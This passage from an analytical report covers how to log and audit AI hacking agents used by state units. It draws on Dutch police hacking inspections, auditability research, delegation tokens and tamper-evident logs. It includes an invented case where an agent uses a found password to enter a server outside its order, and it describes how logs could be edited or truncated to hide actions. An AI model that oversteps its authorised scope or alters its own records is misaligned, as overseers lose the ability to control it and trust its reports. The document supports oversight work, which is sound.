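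The police had the same difficulty when an operation ended. The law requires them to remove the tool from the suspect's device, but only the supplier knew exactly how the tool worked, so nobody else could establish that the removal was complete. The inspectors said the police could not rule out that the supplier had tampered with evidence or left software behind, but did not find that it had done either.

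This contradicted what the minister had told parliament while it was considering the law, which was that hacked devices would not connect to a supplier's server and that suppliers would be unable to install updates by themselves. Prosecutors decided that the nature of the tool made it unsuitable for independent testing by the official testing service. DIGIT ran basic tests of its own on similar devices, but these were of limited value because the supplier updated the tool so often that the version used in an operation usually differed from the one DIGIT had tested.

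The police replied that no alternative offered the same functions without these drawbacks. Inspectie JenV did not dispute this and noted that such access was normal in the market for this kind of software. The reply may explain why the police bought the tool, but it does not make the evidence easier to verify.

The police also took the provisional view that the tool was not part of their technical infrastructure, so the safeguards for that infrastructure did not apply to it. Inspectie JenV answered that the tool stored data and that officers selected data from it, which are features of such infrastructure. The inspectors had the better argument, because on the police's reading a force could avoid the storage rules by leaving its evidence with a contractor.

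An agency that used a company's AI model on the company's servers could have a similar problem. Even with a perfect log of its own harness, the agency might be unable to show that the company had not changed the model between the test and the operation.

### The police objection about evidence

Inspectie JenV concluded that it could not rule out risks to the reliability of the evidence gathered in 2020. In their comments on the draft report, the police wanted this conclusion removed, arguing that judging evidence was a matter for the prosecutor and then the courts. The inspectorate kept it and replied that it was pointing out a risk without ruling on any evidence.

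Courts decide whether evidence is admissible, as the police said, but they see only the cases that prosecutors bring, and a judge who doesn't know a log is missing can't take that into account. The inspectorate also covers intrusions that never lead to a prosecution.

### From checking cases to checking the quality system

The inspectorate stopped checking every intrusion in 2023. In Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2023* (2024), a letter to the minister, it explained that many of its findings had stayed the same from year to year and that the law had not changed. It would now focus on DIGIT's quality system, the procedures and internal checks meant to catch the team's own mistakes. Under the law, supervision was meant to work this way from the start, but that had been impossible because DIGIT had no such system.

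There is a good case for the change. Many of the same problems remained after four years of inspections, and a team that checks its own work can correct an error during an operation instead of months later, when the annual report comes out. But the inspectorate stopped checking individual cases before the new system existed.

Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2024* (2025) covers 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Inspectors interviewed staff and attended team sessions but examined no cases. DIGIT had hired two full-time employees to build the quality system and had completed three of the plan's seven phases, about four months late. The inspectors expected a first working version by the end of 2025. They warned that the delay could prolong a period in which internal checks were limited and no outside body supervised individual cases or information security.

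In 2024, DIGIT again entered a device that the order did not cover. This time it discovered the mistake quickly and reported it to the inspectorate, which credited the team's preparation for the operation. DIGIT also investigated the cause and discussed it within the team. This was a clear improvement on 2020, when inspectors had to point out two such errors.

The inspectors found that DIGIT still noticed incidents mainly because its staff were alert, and they did not credit the logs with revealing the mistake. They repeated their earlier finding that DIGIT made minimal use of logs to look for incidents. DIGIT also had no central register of incidents and no formal policy on reporting them to the inspectorate. If the staff had missed the wrong device in 2024, no inspector would have been checking the case files for it.

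### The government's response in May 2026

In May 2026, the justice minister, D.M. van Weel, responded to an evaluation of the Computer Crime Act III by the WODC, a research centre that studies the justice system. The letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie evaluatie Wet Computercriminaliteit III* (2026), dealt with some of the same problems as the inspectorate, though it was not a reply to it.

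The government plans to drop the principle that the police should use only approved tools. Police would submit every tool to a testing service, which would report how far the tool met the requirements. The prosecutor would decide whether the evidence needed further verification. This would bring the rules closer to practice, since DIGIT had orders for a pre-approved tool in only two of its 28 cases in 2021. It would also give judges and defence lawyers more information than they get when a tool goes untested. The letter does not explain how the service would test a tool whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

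Van Weel, the minister, defended the use of commercial tools as a last resort, arguing that the police still prefer non-commercial tools with similar functions but that these are usually unavailable in practice. The letter's section on hacking contains no proposals to change the logging rules.

The WODC had also questioned whether trial judges examine these tools, because their judgments rarely mention it. Van Weel replied that a judge may examine a tool without mentioning it in the judgment, since the sworn report always states that the police used one and the judge can raise it at the hearing. His answer depends heavily on the sworn report, which prosecutors had told DIGIT to keep to a minimum.

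## What the record of an agent's actions must contain

The Dutch inspectors advised designing a log around what it must reveal. This means starting with a reviewer's questions about actions, authority and targets, then choosing the fields each entry needs to answer them. Each entry must also identify the agent precisely, because several agents may work on one operation at once and their software may change between runs.

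### The fields

An entry normally covers one tool call. It needs the time, the exact command and the result. A summary such as "checked the mail folder" is too vague, because it could describe listing the folder's contents or copying every message in it. The harness should leave out only passwords. *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US standards agency NIST, notes that working credentials often lie unprotected in logs. The harness can write "credential 12" in the command and keep the password in a separate, locked store.

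The entry should also list the files that the command changed. This can be difficult, since a command may change files that are not named in it. Even a successful login usually adds a line to the target's login history. If the harness cannot determine what changed, it should record "unknown" rather than "none".

The record must include retries and refusals, which are easy to lose because they often have no lasting effect on the target. A model may decline an instruction, the harness may block a tool call, or the target may reject a password. A reviewer needs all these events to see how persistently the agent kept trying after something stopped it.

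To identify the actor, the harness should record the exact versions of the model and the harness software, the agent's instructions, the parent agent that started it and the credentials it used. The instructions include the standing text sent with every task and anything the parent agent added. The log should also keep a full copy of any script the agent writes during an operation, to avoid the gap that the Dutch inspectors found. Some developers also log the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected, but a reviewer cannot assume that this text accurately explains the agent's actions.

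To show that an action was authorized, its log entry needs the order's identifier and the scope that applied at the time. For each human approval, the record needs the approver's name, the time, the action, and a copy of what the approver saw. Dotterrer and colleagues expect the volume of agents' findings to overwhelm human operators, and call for research on how to present those findings for quick decisions. A shorter presentation omits some details, so a reviewer needs the copy to know which facts the approver had.

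If nobody approved an action, the entry should say "none", because a blank could also mean that the recorder had failed.

The entry should record the target's internet address, but addresses can be reassigned and several customers may share one machine. It should therefore also include an identifier for the machine itself, the evidence of who owned it and the date of that evidence. It should also list every machine the agent passed through to reach the target, with the password or flaw that got it into each one.

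### An agent that goes from server A to server B

In an invented example, Order 17 allows a police unit to enter server A and copy its messages from 1 to 10 March. An officer gives the task to agent 1, which starts agent 3 to search the server's files. Early on 4 March, agent 3 finds a password in a settings file and uses it to enter server B. The harness requires an officer's approval for any copying of mail, but not for logins.

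| Time, 4 March | Action and result | Actor | Authority | Target and route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:07 | Read a settings file; found credential 12 | Agent 3, for agent 1 | Order 17; approval: none | Server A, from the unit's network |
| 02:10:31 | Tried credential 12 on the account "admin"; server refused | Agent 3, for agent 1 | Order 17; approval: none | Server B, through server A; security certificate names a dental clinic |
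| 02:10:44 | Tried credential 12 on the account "backup"; server accepted | Agent 3, for agent 1 | Order 17; approval: none | Server B, through server A |
| 02:19:30 | Approved copying | Officer 8 | Screen text: "Copy mail archive for Order 17?" | Screen named no server |
| 02:19:33 | Copied the mail archive; received 4,112 messages | Agent 3, for agent 1 | Order 17; approval at 02:19:30 | Server B, through server A |

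The log would store the software versions, the officer's instructions and the scope of Order 17 just once, because they stay the same throughout the run. It would also note that the only known change on server B is the new lines in its login history.

From these entries, a reviewer can establish that the agent acted within the ten days but outside the order, which covered only server A. The officer approved the copying nine minutes after the agent had entered server B, on a screen that did not mention the server. The certificate had already linked the machine to a clinic. Each field is needed to answer a different question.

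| Field removed | Question the reviewer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Time | Did the agent act within the ten days, and did the approval come before the copying? |
| Exact command | Did the agent copy the mail or only list it? |
| Result | Did any messages leave server B? |
| Files changed | Does anything on server B need repair? |
| Retries and refusals | Did the agent try another account after the server had turned it away? |
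| Model and harness versions | Which other operations used the same software and may have the same fault? |
| Instructions | Did someone tell the agent to follow passwords to other machines? |
| Parent agent | Whose task was agent 3 carrying out? |
| Credential used | Was it the password from server A that opened server B? |
| Order's identifier | Which order, if any, did the unit rely on? |
| Scope | Did Order 17 cover server B on 4 March? |
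| Human approval | Did anyone agree to the copying? |
| What the approver saw | Did the officer know that the mail was on server B? |
| Address | Which machine did the agent enter? |
| Evidence of ownership | Could the unit have known that the machine belonged to a clinic? |
| Route | Through whose machine did the agent reach server B? |

Other records may fill some of these gaps. Server B's log, for instance, probably has the time of the login. But it would show a connection from server A, so if the police had not recorded the route, the clinic might blame server A's owner for the break-in.

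The most dangerous gaps leave the record looking complete. If the log omitted the text on the officer's screen, the copying would appear properly approved. Similarly, if a prosecutor extended Order 17 to server B on 6 March, a reviewer who looked up the order in April would find that it covered the server. Only a copy of the scope from 4 March would show that the agent had entered two days before the extension.

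### Why one missing field can defeat a review

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms what a log must contain to support a sound verdict. It defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with its rules and to assign responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible.

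They write the verdict of an audit as five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

In the record of the copying on server B, s is the copying itself. The context, c, includes the refused login, the successful one and the officer's approval. The finding, ν, is "violate" because the rule allows the agent to enter only server A. The chain of responsibility, r, runs from agent 3 through agent 1 to the officer who set the task. The last part, σ, is whatever protects the log against unnoticed changes. Each part depends on a condition the system must meet.

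The condition for s is *action recoverability*, which Nian and colleagues measure by both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. If the log omitted the refused login on server B but kept the other four entries in full, it would score 80 percent for actions and 100 percent for details. If it kept all five entries but lost one of four necessary details from each, it would score 100 percent for actions and 75 percent for details.

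*Lifecycle coverage*, the condition for c, concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In the paper's example, a company's agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets human approval. A log with only the final email could not show whether the agent had worked around the check. The researchers measure both the share of phases recorded and the total amount missing, because a log with 90 percent of the phases may lack a single step or a thousand. They leave open how to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

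*Policy checkability*, the condition for ν, means the log contains enough information to decide mechanically whether the agent followed a rule. The possible answers are "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". The paper considers only rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that the agent must get approval before using a certain tool.

*Responsibility attribution* covers r and requires the whole chain from the software that acted back to the person who started the task. If the log did not name agent 3's parent, a reviewer would know which agent had copied the mail but would not have a complete chain for any of that agent's actions. The last condition, *evidence integrity*, covers σ and ranges from no protection to digital signatures. The other four conditions depend on it because complete entries are of little use if someone could have rewritten them.

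An operation counts as auditable if it reaches the minimum score its operator has set for each condition. The paper gives no guidance on choosing those scores, and for state hacking the choice would be hard. Even a requirement to log 95 percent of actions would allow an agent making two requests per second to leave 60 requests unrecorded in ten minutes, and one of those could be the login to a hospital's network.

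Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, and let S be the set of steps whose entries could supply those fields. The paper proves that if some field in F is missing from every step in S, then π is undecidable from the log. Deciding π requires that the fields recovered from all the steps in S together include everything in F, and a field missing from every step is also missing from the combined set.

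If a log omits the scope of the order, reviewers cannot use that log alone to check whether any action was within scope, no matter how many entries it contains.

The proposition is slightly too strict, because a reviewer can sometimes reach a verdict without every field. Suppose a rule allows an agent to enter only server A, and only from 1 to 10 March. If the log has lost the times but shows an entry to server B, the agent has broken the rule, even though the case is undecidable under the proposition. An agency can avoid this by writing separate rules for the place and the dates. Having every field does not guarantee an answer either. A log might contain an approval in one entry and server B's address in another without showing that anyone approved entry to server B.

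### The evidence that better logs are practical

To find out how well current systems are prepared for audits, Nian and colleagues used a scanner that examines an agent's code without running it. The scanner reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

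The scanner's findings are only indirect evidence about logs, because it did not count missing approvals or targets. The researchers reasonably argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. When the team ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. In the main scan, 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier.

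An agency that builds its own harness can log every tool call with little delay. A program called Aegis intercepts each call, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed record of the full arguments, the output and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to skip logging.

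Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Those figures probably would not hold for state hacking, because the harmless calls were things like database queries and file reads, while a hacking agent's ordinary work consists of actions that such a filter is meant to stop. The unit would need rules based on its order, such as one that holds every call to a machine the order does not name. Aegis recorded which agent made a call more reliably than who had delegated the task to that agent, so it could miss the link from agent 3 to the officer.

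To address missing logs, researchers hid statistical signals in each agent's word choices, so that an auditor with the right keys could later work out which agent had written which part of a shared text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82 to 87 percent of the text's tokens, the small units in which a model writes, to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it still attributed 22 to 24 percent at the agent level, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods.

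This method might help identify which agent wrote each part of a finished intelligence report. It would not recover a deleted command or show whether an order covered server B. An agency would also have to install the signals before the operation. A self-deleting agent that sent back almost nothing would leave little text to analyse.

Members of the team built all three tools but have not yet used them to fully audit any system. Their evidence comes only from open-source software. Even so, given the measured overhead, it is hard to argue that detailed logging is technically infeasible.

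The paper ends with an "Auditability Card" of six questions for developers. The questions cover which actions and phases a system records, which rules a reviewer can check, how far back responsibility can be traced, what protects the log, and what happens if the log goes missing. An army could ask bidders these questions before signing a contract for a hacking agent.

### How authority passes from an officer to a sub-agent

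The chain of responsibility is difficult to record because much delegation between agents is informal. If an officer tells an agent to "collect the suspect's messages", the agent may infer that it can search other servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this implicit delegation. Explicit delegation produces something a reviewer can examine, such as a digital token. A well-scoped token specifies which resources the agent may use, which operations it may perform, for how long and for what purpose, and whether it may pass its authority on.

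The token should carry its issuer's signature, so that others can check where it came from. It should also name the person and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which the agent presents its own credential with the user's token, and the issuing server creates a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. A log based on such tokens would show that agent 1 had acted for the officer, without suggesting that the officer had typed the commands.

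When agent 1 delegates part of the task to agent 3, the new token can add another name to the chain, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain does not automatically narrow the authority at each step. Agent 3 might need only to read settings files on server A, yet inherit all of agent 1's authority. Existing tokens also do not restrict combinations of permitted actions. An agent may be allowed to read files and to log in to machines, but using a password found on one machine to enter another needs a separate decision.

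*AIP* (2026) proposes a token whose permissions each agent can narrow when it delegates a task. Each delegation adds a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes, so a reviewer can trace the limits from one agent to the next. In a working system with several agents, the checks added less than 0.1 percent to the total time, and the software rejected all 600 attacks in the researchers' tests.

An order can also change during an operation. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that looks up an agent's authority in a versioned record and issues a single-use credential. The protocol would have helped the Dutch team that learned too late that its order had been shortened. If the prosecutor had updated the record, the team's next request would have failed.

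One agent may serve two investigations, each under its own order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that lets a shared agent continue as long as one valid line of authority remains. This sensibly keeps the second investigation running when the first order expires, but each log entry must then name the order behind that particular action. Otherwise the unit could use the surviving order to justify work that belonged to the expired one.

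All of these methods depend on an unbroken chain. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. If nobody can establish who started agent 1, agent 3's signed token proves only that agent 1 sent it.

When a business's agent contacts a service, the service can check the agent's token. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its outgoing web requests so that websites can verify their source. But a covert state agent cannot show the target server a signed police order without revealing who is breaking in. The unit's harness, or a gateway on the unit's own network, must therefore check the token before the command leaves, and store the token with the log entry.

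That works only while commands pass through the unit's systems. Software that copies itself from machine to machine, as in the US Army's slides for ECHOTRIBBLE, would have to carry its limits and check them locally. If an enemy captured a copy, a signed order inside it could identify the sender. A random identifier that only the unit can match to an order would be safer, but a reviewer would then depend on the unit to keep the list of matches.

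### Shared credentials and batch approvals

Letting an agent use a person's account is the simplest way to break the chain. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this allows the agent to impersonate the user, and that anyone who obtains a static access key can use it. If three agents shared the officer's account on the unit's systems, the log could show that the officer copied mail at 02:19, when the officer was actually asleep. Each agent should have its own identifier and short-lived credentials, even if it exists for only a few minutes.

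The password that agent 3 found is an exception, because the agent did not choose whose account it opened. Server B would record a login by "backup" whether the clinic's administrator or the police used the password. The unit cannot fix this on server B, so its own log must record which agent used the stolen password.

One approval may reasonably cover a hundred files on a named machine, but it should not cover a machine that nobody knew about when the officer gave it. If the officer had approved "all copying under Order 17" the evening before, the copying at 02:19 would have had a valid approval from someone who had never heard of server B.

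Asking about every action doesn't work either, because a supervisor who is asked too often learns to click "allow", and the log fills up with approvals that mean very little. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals flood a user with login prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. An approved plan, which the post calls a "flight plan", could reduce the number of prompts. For Order 17, the plan might list server A, the folders to search and the dates. The harness would ask again only if the agent tried to go beyond that list, as it did at 02:10:31.

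### The work on identity standards

Standards bodies have begun to work on many of these problems, but mostly for businesses. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link those actions back to human authorisation, but their February draft did not propose a set of log fields.

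The project would build on existing standards where possible, including OAuth, which issues access tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running software its own cryptographic identity. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, though the center has released a summary of those it received. The page now uses "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI".

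Other groups are working on parts of the problem. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, though NIST says this work is at an early stage. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. The industry still has no standard format for such a chain, and *AI Identity* reports that this is a serious obstacle to adoption by businesses.

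A hacking unit could use much of this work inside its own network, where it controls the agents and the harness. But Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to businesses and agencies that can see and control both their agents and the systems those agents access. A state hacking agent works on systems that belong to others, so the standards are unlikely to specify how to record who owns a target or what route the agent took to it.

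### How existing formats compare with the field list

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for monitoring software. It divides a run into "spans", which are timed records of single operations, each linked to the operation that started it. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes span types for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for the agent's identifier, name and description. These conventions are a good basis for recording actions, and the links between spans could connect agent 3 to agent 1.

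The OpenTelemetry (OTel) format for generative AI identifies the software but has no standard place to record who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether it kept to them. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from a software company, argues that the format suits a developer looking for a fault. An auditor also needs the missing information about authority. A unit could add its own fields, but a reviewer of several agencies might then find different fields in each one.

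The conventions are still changing. They had the status "Development" in April 2026, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search using only the old name would miss newer records. A log that an inspector may read years later should state which version of the conventions it uses.

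W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how things came about in terms of entities such as files, activities such as logins, and agents that bear responsibility. It has a standard relation for recording that one agent "acted on behalf of" another. It could also link the settings file on server A to the password and then to the login on server B, which makes it the best of these formats for recording the route. It has no ready-made fields for an order's scope or an officer's screen, and describing thousands of tool calls this way would take considerable work.

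*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives human decisions more prominence. Its log has separate events for approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as compliance. For each decision, the log records the owner, the reason, the scope, any limits and the supporting documents. In one example, a bank investigates bad mortgage advice from a chatbot and uses the log to find which version was running and who had approved it.

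However, the log records a model's training, release and later changes, not an agent's tool calls. It could show who approved agent 3's model for use, but its standard events do not cover the login to server B. The team's demonstration software also stores only hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm whether a surviving copy of a command is genuine, but nobody can read the command from it, so a hacking log would need to keep the command itself.

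| Information | OpenTelemetry | W3C PROV | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and result | Fields for tool calls | Activity with added details | General "details" field |
| Agent and its parent | Agent identifier and linked spans | "Acted on behalf of" relation | One "actor" field |
| Order and scope | No standard field | Needs added fields | Scope and limits in approval events |
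| Human approval | No standard field | Can appear as an activity | Dedicated event with owner and reason |
| What the approver saw | No standard field | Can appear as a linked file | Can appear as a supporting document |
| Target's address | General network fields | Needs added fields | General "details" field |
| Target's owner | No standard field | Needs added fields | No standard field |
| Route to the target | Only if each step has a span | Links between files, passwords and logins | No standard field |

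An agency could combine these by using OpenTelemetry for the tool calls and adding approval events like those of Ojewale and colleagues, with the same run and order identifiers in both. Their design also allows for "profiles", which add requirements for a particular field. A profile for state hacking could require an approval event before an agent first logs in to any machine outside its order. The event would record the machine's address, the evidence of its ownership and the exact text on the approver's screen.

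## Making changes to a log detectable

The entries for Order 17 help a reviewer only if nobody has changed them since that night. Changing "server B" to "server A" in the last row would make it look as though the order covered the copied mail, which could clear the unit of wrongdoing.

Five parties with different powers might make that edit. The agent can run commands, so it can alter any file its account can write to. The operator, the officer who set the task, may want to hide a careless approval but usually works through the unit's own tools. An administrator controls the machine that stores the log and can replace whole files. An intruder, such as a foreign service that breaks into the unit's network, may gain the administrator's powers from that moment on. The agency is the hardest to guard against, because it holds the keys and can order its staff to rewrite anything.

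### Recording outside the agent's reach

The simplest way to protect the log from the agent is to deny the agent access to it, as the Dutch rules do with police hackers. Otherwise, an agent told to erase its traces might erase the log too. One agent has already edited its own public posts.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) treats accountability as one of five kinds of risk that AI agents bring. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued the guidance jointly with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US and the cyber centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026).

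According to *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of the guidance, agents should work in separate areas that have no write access to logs. Pico, in *Six Governments Named the Attack. Nobody Specced the Defense*, reports a further recommendation to hold any agent's request to delete logs until a human approves it. Pico, whose post promotes a commercial logging product, points out that an agent with write access could overwrite a record without asking to delete one. The ban on write access is therefore the more important of the two measures.

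In a hacking unit, the harness or a network gateway would write each entry and send it to a separate machine that accepts additions but no changes. The agent would have no account on that machine, but the administrator would have one and an intruder might get one, so the log also needs protection that doesn't depend on who can log in.

### Hash chains and the missing last entry

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who developed it for dating documents. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If eᵢ is the text of entry i, the software stores with it

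hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on agents, applies this formula to every decision it records.

The five entries for 4 March produce the hashes h₁ to h₅. If somebody edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches h₃, and a reviewer who recomputes the chain will find the break there. But the formula contains no secret, so an administrator who edits entry 3 can also recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅, and the new chain will be consistent.

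Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Suppose the administrator deletes entry 5, which records that the agent copied 4,112 messages. There is no later entry to reveal the deletion, and the first four entries still form a valid chain from h₁ to h₄. The reviewer sees that the agent entered a clinic's server and that an officer approved copying, but not that the agent copied anything.

A checkpoint held by someone else exposes both changes. Suppose the logging machine sends the inspectorate the number of entries (five) and the last hash (h₅) at 02:20. If the unit later hands over four entries, the inspectorate knows that one is missing. If the unit hands over five entries with a recomputed chain, the last hash will differ from the one the inspectorate holds. If the first checkpoint had been due at 03:00 instead, the administrator would have had another 40 minutes to change the log before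 the inspectorate had a hash to compare it with.

### Keys that the machine erases

Forward integrity protects entries that already exist when an intruder takes over the logging machine. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the idea in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used it in a logging scheme for untrusted machines. The machine starts with a secret key, k₁, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the machine computes a tag (a fingerprint that depends on the key as well as the text) and then derives the next key:

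tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag. The machine then erases kᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over at 02:15, after entry 3. The machine now holds only k₄. The intruder can hash it to get k₅ and every later key, but can't run the hash function backwards to recover k₃. An altered entry 3 would therefore have no valid tag, and the trusted party, who can derive every key from k₁, would notice. The intruder could still delete entries 2 and 3. But if the unit's rules require every run to end with a closing entry, the shortened log would need one in position 2, which the intruder can't tag without k₂.

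This would suit software that works alone on an enemy's machines, like the self-copying agents in the US Army's slides. A defender who captured a copy would find only its current key, so they could not forge its earlier log entries.

Log entries that the machine writes after the takeover can't be trusted, because the intruder has the current key. The scheme also does little to restrain the agency. Anyone with k₁ can rewrite the log from the beginning, and an agency that controls the machine could secretly keep k₁ instead of erasing it.

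### Signatures

Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also forge one, since both tasks use the same key. With a digital signature, the owner of a private key signs, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, a signature on the latest hash covers the whole chain.

This stops an operator or intruder who lacks the private key from signing a rewritten log, but an administrator with access to the key, or the agency itself, can still do so. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that a reader of any append-only log still has to trust the operator if the operator's own organisation runs the log.

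Signatures are more useful on approvals, because an approval key can belong to one person. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that each approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. If officer 8 had signed the screen text with a key on a personal smart card, an administrator could not later add the words "on server B" to it undetected.

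### Merkle trees

An inspector who wants to check the first entry of a hash chain against the last hash has to recompute every hash in between. An agent making two requests per second would produce 20,000 log entries in under three hours, and the unit would have to hand over all of them for this check. That is slow and reveals far more than the inspector asked for.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

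R₄ = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the unit gives the inspector that entry, d and H(a ‖ b). The inspector hashes the entry to get c, uses the three hashes to compute the root, and compares it with the root received earlier. This procedure, called an inclusion proof, reveals only hashes of the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the longest proof. A log of 20,000 entries falls between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768), so a proof takes at most 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes.

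A consistency proof establishes that the unit has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the inspectorate already holds R₄, and the unit adds two entries with hashes x and y. The new root should be

R₆ = H( R₄ ‖ H(x ‖ y) )

The unit sends R₆ and H(x ‖ y), and the inspectorate checks the equation using its own copy of R₄. If the unit had built R₆ over an altered version of the first four entries, the equation would fail.

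Crosby and Wallach published efficient versions of both proofs in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), their design needs only a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has since used Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates.

A hash can reveal an entry that is easy to guess. An inspector who knew that an entry read either "approval: none" or "approval: officer 8" could hash both versions and see which one matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

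### Outside witnesses

An administrator can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain, so both depend on somebody else holding a root. That witness could be an inspectorate, an inspector general, a court or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the current time and never sees the log. *NovaFabric* describes a system that seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log.

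*Mandato* plans to use "qualified" timestamps and seals, which come from providers approved under the eIDAS regulation. In the European Union, these give its checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity, so a defendant who disputed the log would have to produce evidence that someone had changed it. The presumption covers changes made after the timestamp, so it would not help a court decide whether the original entries were true.

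Witnesses also need to compare checkpoints with each other, because an agency could keep two logs, one for the inspectorate and one for a legislative committee, each with valid hashes and signatures. Neither reader could discover this alone, but their checkpoints for the same hour would differ.

### What the measured systems cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined several of these methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. Their recorder intercepts each tool call, adds it to a hash chain, and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries. It then links each batch to the one before. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the recorder computes

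Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. Deleting a whole batch would leave a gap in this sequence.

The team tested the design on an artificial log of 10,000 events, making each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two. The figures below are the percentages of changes detected.

| Change to the log | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With roots on a blockchain |
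|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap two entries | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the end of the log. But the two middle columns are probably too favourable, because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes or rebuild the tree, which an administrator could do. The final column is stronger evidence, since an attacker can't alter roots already on the blockchain.

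With every layer running, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The paper's abstract gives 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total, and the added time is about 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. At these rates, 20,000 entries would take roughly 7 seconds of computing and 10 megabytes of storage, which is very little for an operation lasting nearly three hours.

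Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. State hacking may not need a blockchain, because a blockchain's main advantage is that the two sides of a dispute need not agree on a witness beforehand, and a hacking unit usually has an overseer named in law. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the auditor is known in advance, although they did not test one. Their only real agent data were 38 events from five coding runs.

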